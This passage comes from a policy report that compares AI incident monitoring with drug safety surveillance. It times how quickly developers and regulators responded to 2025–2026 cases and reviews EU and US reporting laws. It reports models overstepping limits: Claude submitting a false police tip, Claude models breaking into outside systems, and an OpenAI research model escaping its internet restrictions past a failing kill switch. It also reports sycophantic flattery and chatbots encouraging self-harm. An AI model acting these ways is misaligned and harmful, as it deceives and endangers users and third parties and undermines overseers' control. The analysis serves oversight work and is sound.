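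Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts have to interpret the data, and show how. They focused on California and excluded Teslas, because a human driver supervises them. They assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so the risk depends mainly on how far the cars drive. They then read the individual entries and found three turning points: Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's expansion in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023. They report that these events helped them identify the period of greatest risk in California's record.

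This is more a demonstration than a test, because Abraham and colleagues already knew the outcome and did not ask an independent panel to judge the phases without seeing California's data. Their assumption also rules out a software update that makes the cars more dangerous, which is exactly what a safety monitor should look for. Expert judgement may well be better than the statistical rules, but we do not yet know how much better.

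There is no official record of deepfake incidents to check against. Abraham and colleagues estimated exposure from the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight open-source deepfake tools, which is only loosely related to how much people use them. After adjusting for estimated exposure and public interest in the topic, they found that the risk rose in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged, and stayed high for the remaining 43 months. Detecting this earlier might not have helped much, because people have copied the tools thousands of times and nobody can recall the copies, whereas with robotaxis a regulator can call the company.

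### Estimating harm and use separately

Mengesha and colleagues start from a precise question instead of a count. They specify who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For self-driving cars, they ask how many incidents with injury or property damage occur per million miles on US public roads in a year.

They then estimate the total harm and the total exposure for two periods, using direct measurements if possible. If there are none, they combine indirect sources, and if that doesn't work, they ask experts for a plausible range. If that range spans more than a factor of 100, they give no estimate. Finally, they compare the two periods and put the harm in one of four categories.

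| | Harm per use is falling | Harm per use is rising |
|---|---|---|
| **Use is growing** | Mitigating | Escalating |
| **Use is shrinking** | Receding | Concentrating |

A fifth category, "unclassifiable", covers cases where the evidence does not show the direction of change. The method also gives a probability for each category, based on how uncertain the analyst thinks the estimates are.

Self-driving cars are an easy case because companies must report crashes to the federal road safety agency. It recorded 537 relevant crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. But the estimated distance driven grew from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. Mengesha and colleagues classify this as "mitigating", with a probability of 91%. Someone who saw only the crash count would probably have concluded the cars were getting more dangerous.

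Three other cases could not be classified: cyberattacks on large financial firms, investment scams that use deepfakes, and wrongful arrests after a mistaken facial-recognition match. Attackers do not announce their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many attacks there were. Victims often do not report the harm either. Mengesha and colleagues cite surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 5% of fraud victims complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a US consumer organisation. The reporting rate for drug reactions is similar.

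#### Chatbots and self-harm

Mengesha and colleagues also applied the method to chatbots and self-harm, the subject of several recent lawsuits. They asked how many conversations there are each year in which a US user seeks support about suicidal thoughts or self-harm and the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The answer varies enormously with the source.

| Source and method | 2024 | 2025 |
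|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database, matching entries | 2 | 12 |
| AI Incident Database, cases those entries represent | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| OECD monitor, matching entries | 8 | 77 |
| OECD monitor, individual cases without duplicates | 1 | 3 |
| Estimate from usage figures | 2.4 million | 4 million |

The 12 entries for 2025 include six individual cases, three safety tests and three stories about many users at once. A language model estimated how many cases each entry represented, for a total of 10,014 to 110,025. Two of the stories account for nearly all of that total. One covers OpenAI's disclosure of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other covers a survey of chatbot characters that promote self-harm and other dangers. Without them, the total would probably be a few dozen at most.

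A single disclosure like OpenAI's can therefore move the estimate from about a dozen cases to thousands or tens of thousands, even if users are no worse off than before. OpenAI's figure is also a count of users who showed signs of suicidal intent, while the question was about bad responses from the chatbot. Publishing such a figure also makes a company look far worse than its competitors. As of May 2026, Google had released no such figure for Gemini, the second most widely used chatbot.

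The estimate in millions also relies largely on OpenAI's figures. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the number of weekly US chatbot users grew from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. They assumed that 0.15% of these users discuss suicidal plans or intent in a given week, as OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT, and that other chatbots respond no better or worse than OpenAI's. This gives about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The share with an undesired response fell from 60% to about a third, so they classify the harm as "mitigating", but with a probability of only 59%.

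The yearly total rose by two-thirds from 2024 to 2025, but the weekly number of undesired responses was slightly lower at the end of 2025 than at the start of 2024. On the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 a week in January 2024 and roughly 150,000 by July 2025, because many more people were using chatbots that responded no better. By December, after OpenAI had changed its default model twice, there were about 29,000.

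If the true share of users were half of OpenAI's 0.15%, the totals would halve in both years and the category would stay the same. An error in the rate at which the models respond well would matter much more, because the whole improvement comes from that rate. The "mitigating" label therefore depends mostly on one company's evaluation of its own product, whose results Mengesha and colleagues applied to competitors that may not have improved.

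### How the databases compare with drug reports

| | Spontaneous drug reports in the EU | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Doctors, patients and companies | Volunteers, mostly using news articles | Journalists, through a news service |
| What is standardised | Report forms and medical terms | A definition that editors apply | A definition that language models apply |
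| Is exposure known? | Not from the reports, but sales and prescriptions give an estimate | Rarely | Rarely |
| Who must read the reports? | EMA and national agencies, on a schedule | Nobody | Nobody |

AI incident databases also receive far fewer reports than drug safety databases. Editors added 466 entries to the AI Incident Database in the year to July 2026, and EudraVigilance, at its 2025 rate, receives that many reports in less than two and a half hours. Disproportionality analysis would suit AI incidents in that it does not need exposure data, but it does need many reports from a fairly stable mix of reporters. In Atherton's May to July list, 14 of the 25 entries about political influence concern Kosovo. A disproportionality test would have flagged political manipulation there because an editor had spent time looking for it.

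The databases are more useful as collections of cases. One well-documented case can show that a kind of harm exists, however many people were exposed, and a court filing about a chatbot may contain far more detail than a typical drug report. Drug regulators have often acted on well-documented cases, but their staff had a duty to read the reports and could ask the doctor for more information. Some laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents to the authorities, but the people who run these databases and the volunteers who fill them have no power to demand a company's records.

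### What developers can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can get both numbers that the public databases lack from its logs. It knows how many conversations took place and can estimate how many fit a worrying pattern. It also knows which version of the model each user had, so within days it can calculate a rate and check whether the rate changed after an update. Outsiders usually have to wait until the company decides to publish something.

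Conversations with chatbots are often private, so companies have reason to limit how many of them employees read. In 2024, Anthropic described one solution, a system called Clio. A language model summarises conversations without identifying details, and software groups similar summaries. Analysts then see descriptions of the groups instead of the conversations. Like active surveillance of health records, this can show a pattern that nobody had thought to look for. But Clio leaves out groups below a minimum size to protect users' privacy, which could hide a rare harm.

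Usage data can also show how people misuse a model. Mengesha and colleagues describe figures that Anthropic supplied for a report by the telecoms company Verizon, covering 793 people or groups that broke Anthropic's rules between March 2025 and February 2026. The median person or group sought the model's help with about 15 hacking techniques. Newspapers could hardly have compiled this figure, because most victims of a cyberattack never learn which tools the attacker used. Anthropic, however, may not know which of the attacks succeeded.

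Many harms leave little or no trace in a developer's logs because they happen to someone who never used the product. Four of Atherton's groups for May to July 2026, covering scams, political influence, sexual images, and other misuse of people's identities or likenesses, make up 76 of the 148 entries. In most of those 76, the victim was probably not the user. If someone made a fake video with a company's online service, the logs may contain the request, but if they used open-source software on their own computer, the developer has no log to search.

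The same problem arises when a business or public body uses AI to make decisions about people. A facial-recognition company may be able to see that the police ran a search and got a match, but not that they arrested the wrong person. The maker of a hiring tool can see the tool's scores, but not which rejected applicants would have done the job well.

Even when the person harmed is the user, a chatbot company may not know whether someone who stops writing has recovered, switched to a competitor or died. Unlike the Vaccine Safety Datalink, the company normally has no medical records to link with its own. Doctors could supply some of the missing information by asking patients about chatbot use after a suicide attempt or psychotic episode, much as they already ask about medicines.

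## How long AI developers and regulators took: timed cases from 2025 and 2026

AI companies have published dated accounts of some of their failures, and dates for others come from lawsuits, police and regulators. We divide each case into the same three delays as the drug histories. But a developer sometimes finds a harm in its own logs before anyone complains, so here the reporting delay ends with the first complaint or the company's discovery, whichever came first.

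Companies usually took some action within days or weeks of accepting there was a problem. But they sometimes needed months to discover it, and the strictest limit on teenagers' use of a chatbot came more than a year after the first lawsuit.

### A flattering update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

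OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company finished releasing a model update on a Friday. Staff watched user feedback and internal data over the weekend, and by Sunday, three days after the release began, they were sure that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they reduced the problem by changing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday they began a rollback to the previous version. This took about 24 hours and was complete about two days after they had recognized the problem.

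Even five days is a lot of exposure for such a popular product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If all of them had used the new version for the full five days, their exposure would have totaled about 360 million user-weeks. A drug with 50,000 users would take 137 years to reach that total. The true figure is lower, because the release was gradual and some people used other models.

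Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, although none named sycophancy as the problem. Staff considered holding the update back, but the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who had tried it in an A/B test (a comparison with the old version) liked it. OpenAI released the update and later called this the wrong decision.

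Comparing an update with the old version is the right way to catch a bad one, but OpenAI measured the wrong outcome. It looked at thumbs-up ratings, preferences and usage, and people often like being flattered. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and believes this helped make the model sycophantic. The test therefore measured the same user approval that the model had been trained partly to win, so a larger test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the update.

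The testers' unease was weak evidence, and OpenAI doesn't report how often testers feel the same way about updates that turn out to be fine. But users would have lost very little if OpenAI had delayed the update by a week or two to investigate, so weak evidence was enough to justify a delay. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and promised to block releases based on such impressions, even when the measurements look good.

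### Complaints that looked like noise

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's servers made its Claude models give worse answers. Nobody has linked the faults to an injury, but the case shows how hard it can be to recognise a problem from complaints alone.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the first fault began on 5 August, when the company's systems started sending 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Users began complaining in early August, but staff could not distinguish these complaints from the usual variation in feedback. They opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. A routine change on 29 August made the fault much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

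A rough calculation shows why the early complaints looked like noise. If users normally find 5% of answers poor, and every misdirected request produced a poor one, the share of poor answers would have risen to about 5.8% in early August. A company with millions of requests could easily measure that difference if it could judge every answer. But it had only complaints, and their number can change by 15% because of a popular social media post or a competitor's new product. By the worst hour, the share of poor answers would have been about 20%, which is hard to miss.

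The faults also affected users unevenly, because once the system had sent someone to a wrong server, it tended to send their next messages there too. Some people had a consistently bad experience while most noticed nothing. Anthropic ran Claude on three kinds of hardware, and the symptoms differed between them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that outside commenters saw the mix of hardware as a difficulty. Anthropic's privacy rules protect users, but they also limited which conversations engineers could read, which made it harder to find examples of the problem.

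The first announcement of a fix came slightly too soon. It described two faults as resolved, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quoted it on 9 September. Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the incident log on its status page, recorded that one of these faults had also affected another model. The log then reported that staff had found the causes and put fixes in place for all the known faults. The assessment delay was about three weeks, and the response delay was about two weeks.

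### Chatbots and self-harm

Linking a suicide to a chatbot is harder than tracing a bad answer to a server, because families often learn about the conversations only after the death. Most of the dates in these cases come from lawsuits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2023 | A Belgian newspaper reports the death of a man who had confided in a chatbot on the app Chai |
| November 2023 | A 13-year-old girl in Colorado dies after using Character.AI, an app with chatbots that play characters |
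| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, aged 14, dies in Florida after months of using Character.AI |
| October 2024 | Setzer's mother sues Character.AI, which announces new safety measures the same day |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, aged 16, dies in California after months of using ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | The Colorado girl's parents sue Character.AI; OpenAI introduces parental controls |
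| October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots; Character.AI announces that it will end open-ended chats for under-18s |
| November 2025 | Character.AI's age limit takes effect |
| January 2026 | California's law takes effect |

The public learned of Setzer's case almost eight months after his death. Character.AI responded at once with a pop-up message pointing users to a suicide prevention line. It added a separate model for teenagers in December 2024 and reports for parents in March 2025. The age limit took effect 13 months after the lawsuit. As with the drugs that carried a warning before they left the market, the delay depends on which step we count as the response, and here it ranges from a day to more than a year.

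OpenAI was faster, releasing parental controls 34 days after the Raine lawsuit and five and a half months after the death. But these controls only help if a parent knows about the account and sets them up.

The Colorado case shows that a measured delay can grow when an earlier death becomes public. Until September 2025, Setzer's was the earliest death that a lawsuit had blamed on Character.AI. The Colorado girl had died three months before him, but her case took 22 months to become public. Counting from her death, the age limit took two years instead of 21 months.

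The report about the Belgian man came well before any of these deaths, but it concerned a different company's app, and other developers apparently did not treat it as a warning about their own. French officials made a similar mistake when they restricted the fenfluramines but not benfluorex, even though the body converts both into the same substance. The developers' mistake is easier to excuse, because a single newspaper story is weaker evidence than a large study, and chatbots differ more from each other than those drugs do.

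#### What the companies knew, and when

Both companies announced changes on or soon after the day they were sued, but neither has said when its staff first recognised the problem, so the assessment delay may not be as close to zero as it looks. Raine's parents allege that OpenAI's systems had flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. If so, the first warning was in the company's records before he died, and most of the delay came from having nobody whose job was to act on it. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death, but it acknowledged on the day of the lawsuit that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations.

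No court has decided whether a chatbot caused any of these deaths. Character.AI and Google, which had close ties to the company, agreed in January 2026 to settle with several families, so those cases will not produce a ruling. Lonely or suicidal teenagers may turn to chatbots because they are already unwell, much as doctors may have prescribed rofecoxib to patients who were already at risk. With so many teenage users, some would have died by suicide anyway. The transcripts still make these cases stronger than timing alone would, because they show what the chatbot wrote. It was reasonable to restrict the products before anyone had proved they caused deaths, since a teenager loses little if a chatbot stops playing a character.

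California's legislature passed its law within a year of the Setzer lawsuit. Among other things, the law requires companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill the day he signed it, saying the bill might keep minors from using such chatbots at all. Sixteen days later, Character.AI announced that it would largely bar minors from using its chatbots.

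### A warning that OpenAI judged insufficient

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, most of them at a local school. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) and the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reported the ban, and OpenAI confirmed it.

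O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system had detected the account. Human reviewers banned it for breaking the rules, but did not refer it to the police because they did not find the "credible and imminent planning" that the company required. About a dozen employees had debated whether to tell the police, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised by Particle.news in *OpenAI Banned Tumbler Ridge Suspect’s ChatGPT Account in 2025, Didn’t Alert Police*.

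So OpenAI detected the warning in the first account, but discounted it. Of the AI cases, this one most resembles the drug histories, and it raises the same problem of hindsight. We know about this account because of what happened eight months later, but we don't know how many similar accounts OpenAI reviewed whose owners never hurt anyone. Suppose OpenAI banned 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of those users went on to attack someone. Referring them all would give the police 1,000 names for every attacker, and many people would get a frightening visit from the police because of a story they were writing.

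That argument justifies having a threshold, but not necessarily the one OpenAI used. People who plan violence may not tell a chatbot whom they will attack, how or when. O'Leary wrote that the company had since made its criteria more flexible for this reason and would refer the same account today. The letter does not include the number of additional referrals the new criteria produce, so we can't judge how many false alarms they cause.

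We also don't know whether a referral would have prevented the attack. Police had already visited the attacker's home over mental health concerns and had at one point removed guns, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI might have prompted them to look again, or made little difference.

The ban was less effective than it seemed. After police released the attacker's name, OpenAI discovered a second account that its system for catching repeat offenders had missed. Banning someone from a free online service is quite different from withdrawing a drug, because the person can sign up again.

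OpenAI gave the police its information after the attack. But provincial officials complained that the company had met them the next day without mentioning the flagged conversations, according to Particle.news. In April OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police before the attack. British Columbia's premier called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", the German broadcaster DW reported.

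### Actions that nobody reported

Newer AI models can act on websites as well as answer questions, and the people affected may not realise an AI was responsible. Late on 18 July 2026, during an automated test, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the website gave no description.

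ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports, from a police statement, that Anthropic found the false tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police on 7 October. Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes this case and others. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

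The tip did little damage because, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports, the website marked it as spam and nobody forwarded it to detectives. That also meant the police had no chance to report it to Anthropic. Even if a detective had read the tip, it would probably have looked like a vague message from a member of the public. Only the developer had a record showing where it came from, so the reporting delay depended entirely on when the developer checked.

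Seventy-two days is quick compared with drug regulators, but Anthropic had a much easier task. A doctor who sees a heart attack has to work out whether a painkiller caused it, whereas Anthropic only had to search a transcript of exactly what its model did and when. The company had told the model not to log in, create accounts, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms. If staff had not thought to forbid this, they may well not have thought to monitor for it either.

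Nine more days passed before Anthropic told the police. It may have spent some of that time checking the facts and finding related cases, but it could have phoned the police before completing a full report. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that by 9 October, Anthropic had also switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

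#### An incident that the first search missed

An earlier case took longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four times Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. The search missed the fourth, from January 2026, because it left out some of the relevant transcripts. Staff noticed those transcripts in August only because they were gathering files for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models.

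The delay was therefore about seven months, although the evidence had been in Anthropic's records from the start. An outside evaluator's involvement helped end the delay, even if by accident.

Anthropic then widened its search, using software to check about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The software picked out 9.2 million, roughly one in 50. A Claude model reviewed those and found the same four incidents again, but no others as serious. This is active surveillance on a scale that drug regulators can't match, and it suggests that a company can search its records quickly once it knows what to look for. A Claude model checking other Claude models might overlook the same things they do, but finding the four known incidents is some evidence that the search worked.

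Anthropic published that result on 9 September and found the false police tip 19 days later. Both statements can be true, because the company considers the tip much less serious than the break-ins. Still, a search for one kind of harm can miss another kind in the same company's records.

### A pause in training

OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model got around restrictions on its internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) dates the escape to the same day. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that the pause covered training, evaluation and use of the models with tools. The pause ended on 1 October.

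The three delays totaled less than a day, making this the fastest response of any case here. Responding quickly was easier because OpenAI was watching its own computers and did not need an outside report, and because the models were not yet on sale, so customers lost nothing. But the company had a commercial reason not to stop, since it lost 11 days of work on its best models while competitors carried on.

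A company can recognise a problem immediately and still be unable to stop it. TechSpot reported that OpenAI's kill switch had failed during the response. In November, OpenAI said that a central system could now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October, reports that before training resumed, the company moved the work to environments without internet access and had its strongest models look for ways out. The pause gave OpenAI time to make these changes, just as the ten-day Johnson & Johnson pause gave American officials time to warn doctors about heparin. Nobody outside OpenAI has shown whether 11 days was long enough.

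### Robotaxis

In most of these cases, the developer decided for itself what to do. But a robotaxi company needs a state permit in California, so officials there can act even if the company disagrees. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had driven into a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year.

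Officials could act without showing that anyone had been hurt, and Waymo says nobody was. The order was narrow, and the cars kept running on city streets, where they give more than half a million rides a week. The order was closer to a restriction on who may receive a drug than to a withdrawal of the drug.

It may also make some passengers less safe, because they now have to travel with a human driver instead. Waymo calculates that its cars are involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over comparable distances. But that figure comes from the company and covers all its driving, most of which has been on ordinary streets, so the difference on freeways may not be the same.

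Waymo also issued two safety recalls on the same day in November, one of them before it had a fix, Carscoops reported. A robotaxi recall usually means a software update and a formal notice to the federal road safety agency, so the cars don't have to return to a garage.

An earlier recall has clearer dates. From August 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The federal agency opened an investigation in October, after a video showed a similar case in Atlanta. Waymo updated its software in November and announced a recall in December. By then the district had counted about 20 violations, some of them after the update.

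The school buses had cameras, so the district could count violations without relying on Waymo or on the news, which took a mean of 170 days to report self-driving incidents. The district could also see that the first repair had not fully worked. None of the chatbot cases had an independent record like this.

### Where the time went

The table lists the cases with enough dates to compare.

| Case | Reporting delay | Assessment delay | Response delay |
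|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattering update | Hours or days | At most 3 days after release began | Hours to a partial fix; about 2 days to a full rollback |
| Claude's server faults | Days | About 3 weeks | About 2 weeks |
| Character.AI and Sewell Setzer | 8 months | Unknown; the company acted on the day of the lawsuit | Same day to first measures; 13 months to the age limit |
| ChatGPT and Adam Raine | 4½ months, or none if the company's own flags count | Unknown | 5 weeks from the lawsuit to parental controls |
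| Tumbler Ridge | None: OpenAI flagged the account 8 months before the attack | Within the same month | Account banned the same month; police told only after the attack |
| False police tip | 72 days | None | 9 days to tell the police |
| Security incident of January 2026 | About 7 months | Short | Less than 6 weeks to publication |
| OpenAI's research model | Less than a day | Less than a day | Less than a day |
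| Waymo and school buses | Unclear | About 2 months to a federal investigation | About 2 months from there to a recall |

OpenAI could undo the GPT-4o update quickly because it had a recent version to restore and ran every copy of the model itself. Neither advantage helps when the harm comes from the product as a whole. Teenagers had formed attachments to fictional characters in every earlier version of Character.AI, since that was much of the app's appeal. Raine died two weeks before the flattering update, so the rollback probably restored a version of GPT-4o that he had used.

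The problems took a long time to recognize, for different reasons. Anthropic received many complaints about its server faults but could not tell what they meant. Nobody complained about the false tip or the January incident, and the company had not searched the right records. In the self-harm cases, families had to find the conversations, suspect the chatbot and then go to a lawyer.

#### Commercial and legal interests

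User approval helped the flattering GPT-4o update pass its tests in April. In August, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but many users missed the old model's warmth, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. OpenAI retired the model from ChatGPT in February 2026. Doctors and patients sometimes want to keep a risky drug because nothing else works for the patient. Some of the people who wanted GPT-4o back may have had equally good reasons, but the warmth they missed was also the trait that worried safety researchers.

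Character.AI probably had reasons besides money for its delay. The company said that under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it could afford the age limit. It may have hoped that gentler measures would be enough, or expected teenagers to lie about their age.

Lawsuits brought the self-harm cases to light and probably hastened the companies' changes. But a company being sued has reason to avoid admitting what it knew and when, which may be why the assessment delays in those cases remain unknown. Character.AI argued in court that its chatbots' output was protected speech while it was adding safeguards to the same chatbots. Settlements also keep much of the evidence from the public. In the benfluorex and valproate cases, official inquiries eventually filled such gaps by publishing internal documents, but no government has yet held a comparable inquiry into a chatbot.

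### Cases that nobody can time

All these delays come from cases that a company, a family or an official made public. The cases are few and were not chosen at random, so their average would be a poor guide to AI companies in general. OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of them. Their models may fail more often than others, but they are also two of the largest developers and publish unusually detailed accounts of their failures, while a company that never searches its transcripts will have no delays to report.

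Disclosed cases may be faster or slower than typical ones. Companies may prefer to publish failures they handled well, such as a fault they fixed within a weekend. But journalists and lawyers look for cases that companies handled badly, which is how the public learned about Tumbler Ridge. We don't know which effect is stronger.

The table above also lacks slow cases because harms that take a long time to recognise may not have been recognised yet. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so by December 2026 no harm from it could have gone unrecognised for more than about four years, while the drug studies included delays of several decades. Lists of withdrawn drugs made recent regulators look quicker for the same reason. If the table had been compiled in July 2026, it would have left out the January security incident, which Anthropic had not yet found, and responses would have looked faster.

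Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts avoided part of this problem by starting from records rather than complaints. But it looked mainly for one kind of event and covered only the company's internal work, so it could not show what had happened to customers. To measure how quickly AI companies act, researchers would need the dates of every incident above some agreed level of severity, including those still open and those that caused no scandal. At present, they depend on which incidents the companies choose to publish.

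## Reporting duties and powers to act on AI incidents

Laws in the EU and California now require AI developers to report some incidents to the authorities, and a New York law will do so from 2027. These laws set deadlines in days, but the days are counted only from when the developer knows about the incident. In several of the timed cases, the longest delay came before that point.

### What the laws require

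The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. Article 55 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports. METR's *Frontier AI regulations* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the companies that signed the code's safety chapter.

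California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model using at least 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's RAISE Act will also cover only a handful of companies, according to Mengesha and colleagues.

| | EU, Article 73 | EU, Article 55 and the code | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | In practice from December 2027 | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | Since January 2026 | From 2027 |
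| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | Developers above the computing threshold | A few frontier developers |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Catastrophic harm; injury after theft or loss of control of a model; a model deceiving its developer to evade controls | Catastrophic harm, security breaches, loss of control |
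| Clock starts | When the provider, or sometimes the business using the system, learns of the incident | When the provider learns that its model was involved | On discovery | When the developer determines that an incident occurred |
| Deadline | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or widespread infringements | 15 days; 10 for a death; 5 for a cybersecurity breach; 2 for infrastructure | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
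| Who receives it | National authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| Published? | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | Only an anonymised yearly summary, from 2027 | No duty to publish individual reports |
| Can the recipient restrict the product? | Yes | Yes | No | No |

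Article 73 began to apply in August 2026, but almost nobody has to comply with it yet, because the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are not yet in effect. They start to apply in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The reporting duty could then reveal harms that the incident databases miss, since a rejected borrower seldom knows that software made the decision.

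The Commission also missed its August 2025 deadline for guidance on Article 73. Its draft, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE* (2025), came out the following month and aims to align reports with the OECD's framework. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, still listed the guidance as a draft after the Act's July 2026 amendments.

As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI-specific incident reports. Their count apparently leaves out rules for particular products, such as the crash reports that American robotaxi companies must file. The main change since then to the laws they counted is the EU amendment that postponed the high-risk rules.

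Outsiders cannot tell how well the new duties work because they cannot read the reports. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law, according to Sidley's *Cal SB53 Artificial Intelligence Models Large Developers*. As of early December 2026, no penalty for a late or missing report under any of these laws appears to have become public.

### Which harms count

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes a single death to which an AI system contributed "directly or indirectly" (quoted in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If a chatbot encouraged one teenager's suicide, the developer would probably have to report it in the EU but not in California, where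 most of the leading developers are based.

Even under the EU's rules, a companion app that runs on a less capable model and is not classified as high-risk would probably fall under neither duty. Critics of SB 53 told CalMatters (2025) that its definition of catastrophic risk omits disinformation and discrimination, and that the law does not apply to systems that governments use to profile people. A computing threshold may also become outdated, because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer operations.

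In California, an incident report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model, according to Counsel Stack's copy of the statute. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) calls for much more, including the chain of events, the harm, the company's response and eventually a root cause analysis. Companies must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

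Neither list includes the number of people using the model, which the authorities would need to calculate a rate. They could ask the developer for it, but a standard form would save time and make companies easier to compare.

### Why a filing deadline comes too late

A filing deadline can shorten only the delay after the filing period begins. Anthropic took 72 days to discover that its model had sent the police a false tip, and nine more to tell them. Even if the law had covered the case, a limit of 15 days from discovery would not have required Anthropic to tell the police any sooner.

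Deadlines under the code can start later than those under Article 73. The current text of Article 73, on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, counts from the day the provider or the business using the system learns of the incident. The code counts from when the company learns that its model was involved. A developer could read about a suicide in a newspaper and have no deadline under the code until it had reason to connect the death with its chatbot. In the self-harm cases, making that connection was often the slowest step.

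Such deadlines also give companies a reason not to look for incidents. Two other EU provisions counter this incentive. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to "actively and systematically" collect data on how their systems perform. The code requires companies to check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to tell users how to report a problem. These duties could shorten the reporting and assessment delays, so they may matter more than the deadlines.

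But Mengesha and colleagues point out that neither Article 72 nor the code specifies how companies should analyse the data they collect. A company could gather thousands of complaints, never compare them with a background rate, and still argue that it had complied. The European Commission has until September 2027 to adopt a template for the monitoring plan, according to its *Article 72* page. Article 72 also exempts sensitive operational data held by the police, so a facial-recognition company might still not learn that its software had led to a wrongful arrest.

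Some people can report without waiting for the developer. Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the Commission if they think its developer has broken the rules, including the duty to report incidents. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes a California portal where developers and the public can report critical safety incidents. But few members of the public will ever witness a critical safety incident such as the theft of a model. They are much more likely to see a chatbot encourage self-harm, which usually doesn't qualify.

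### Who can restrict a model

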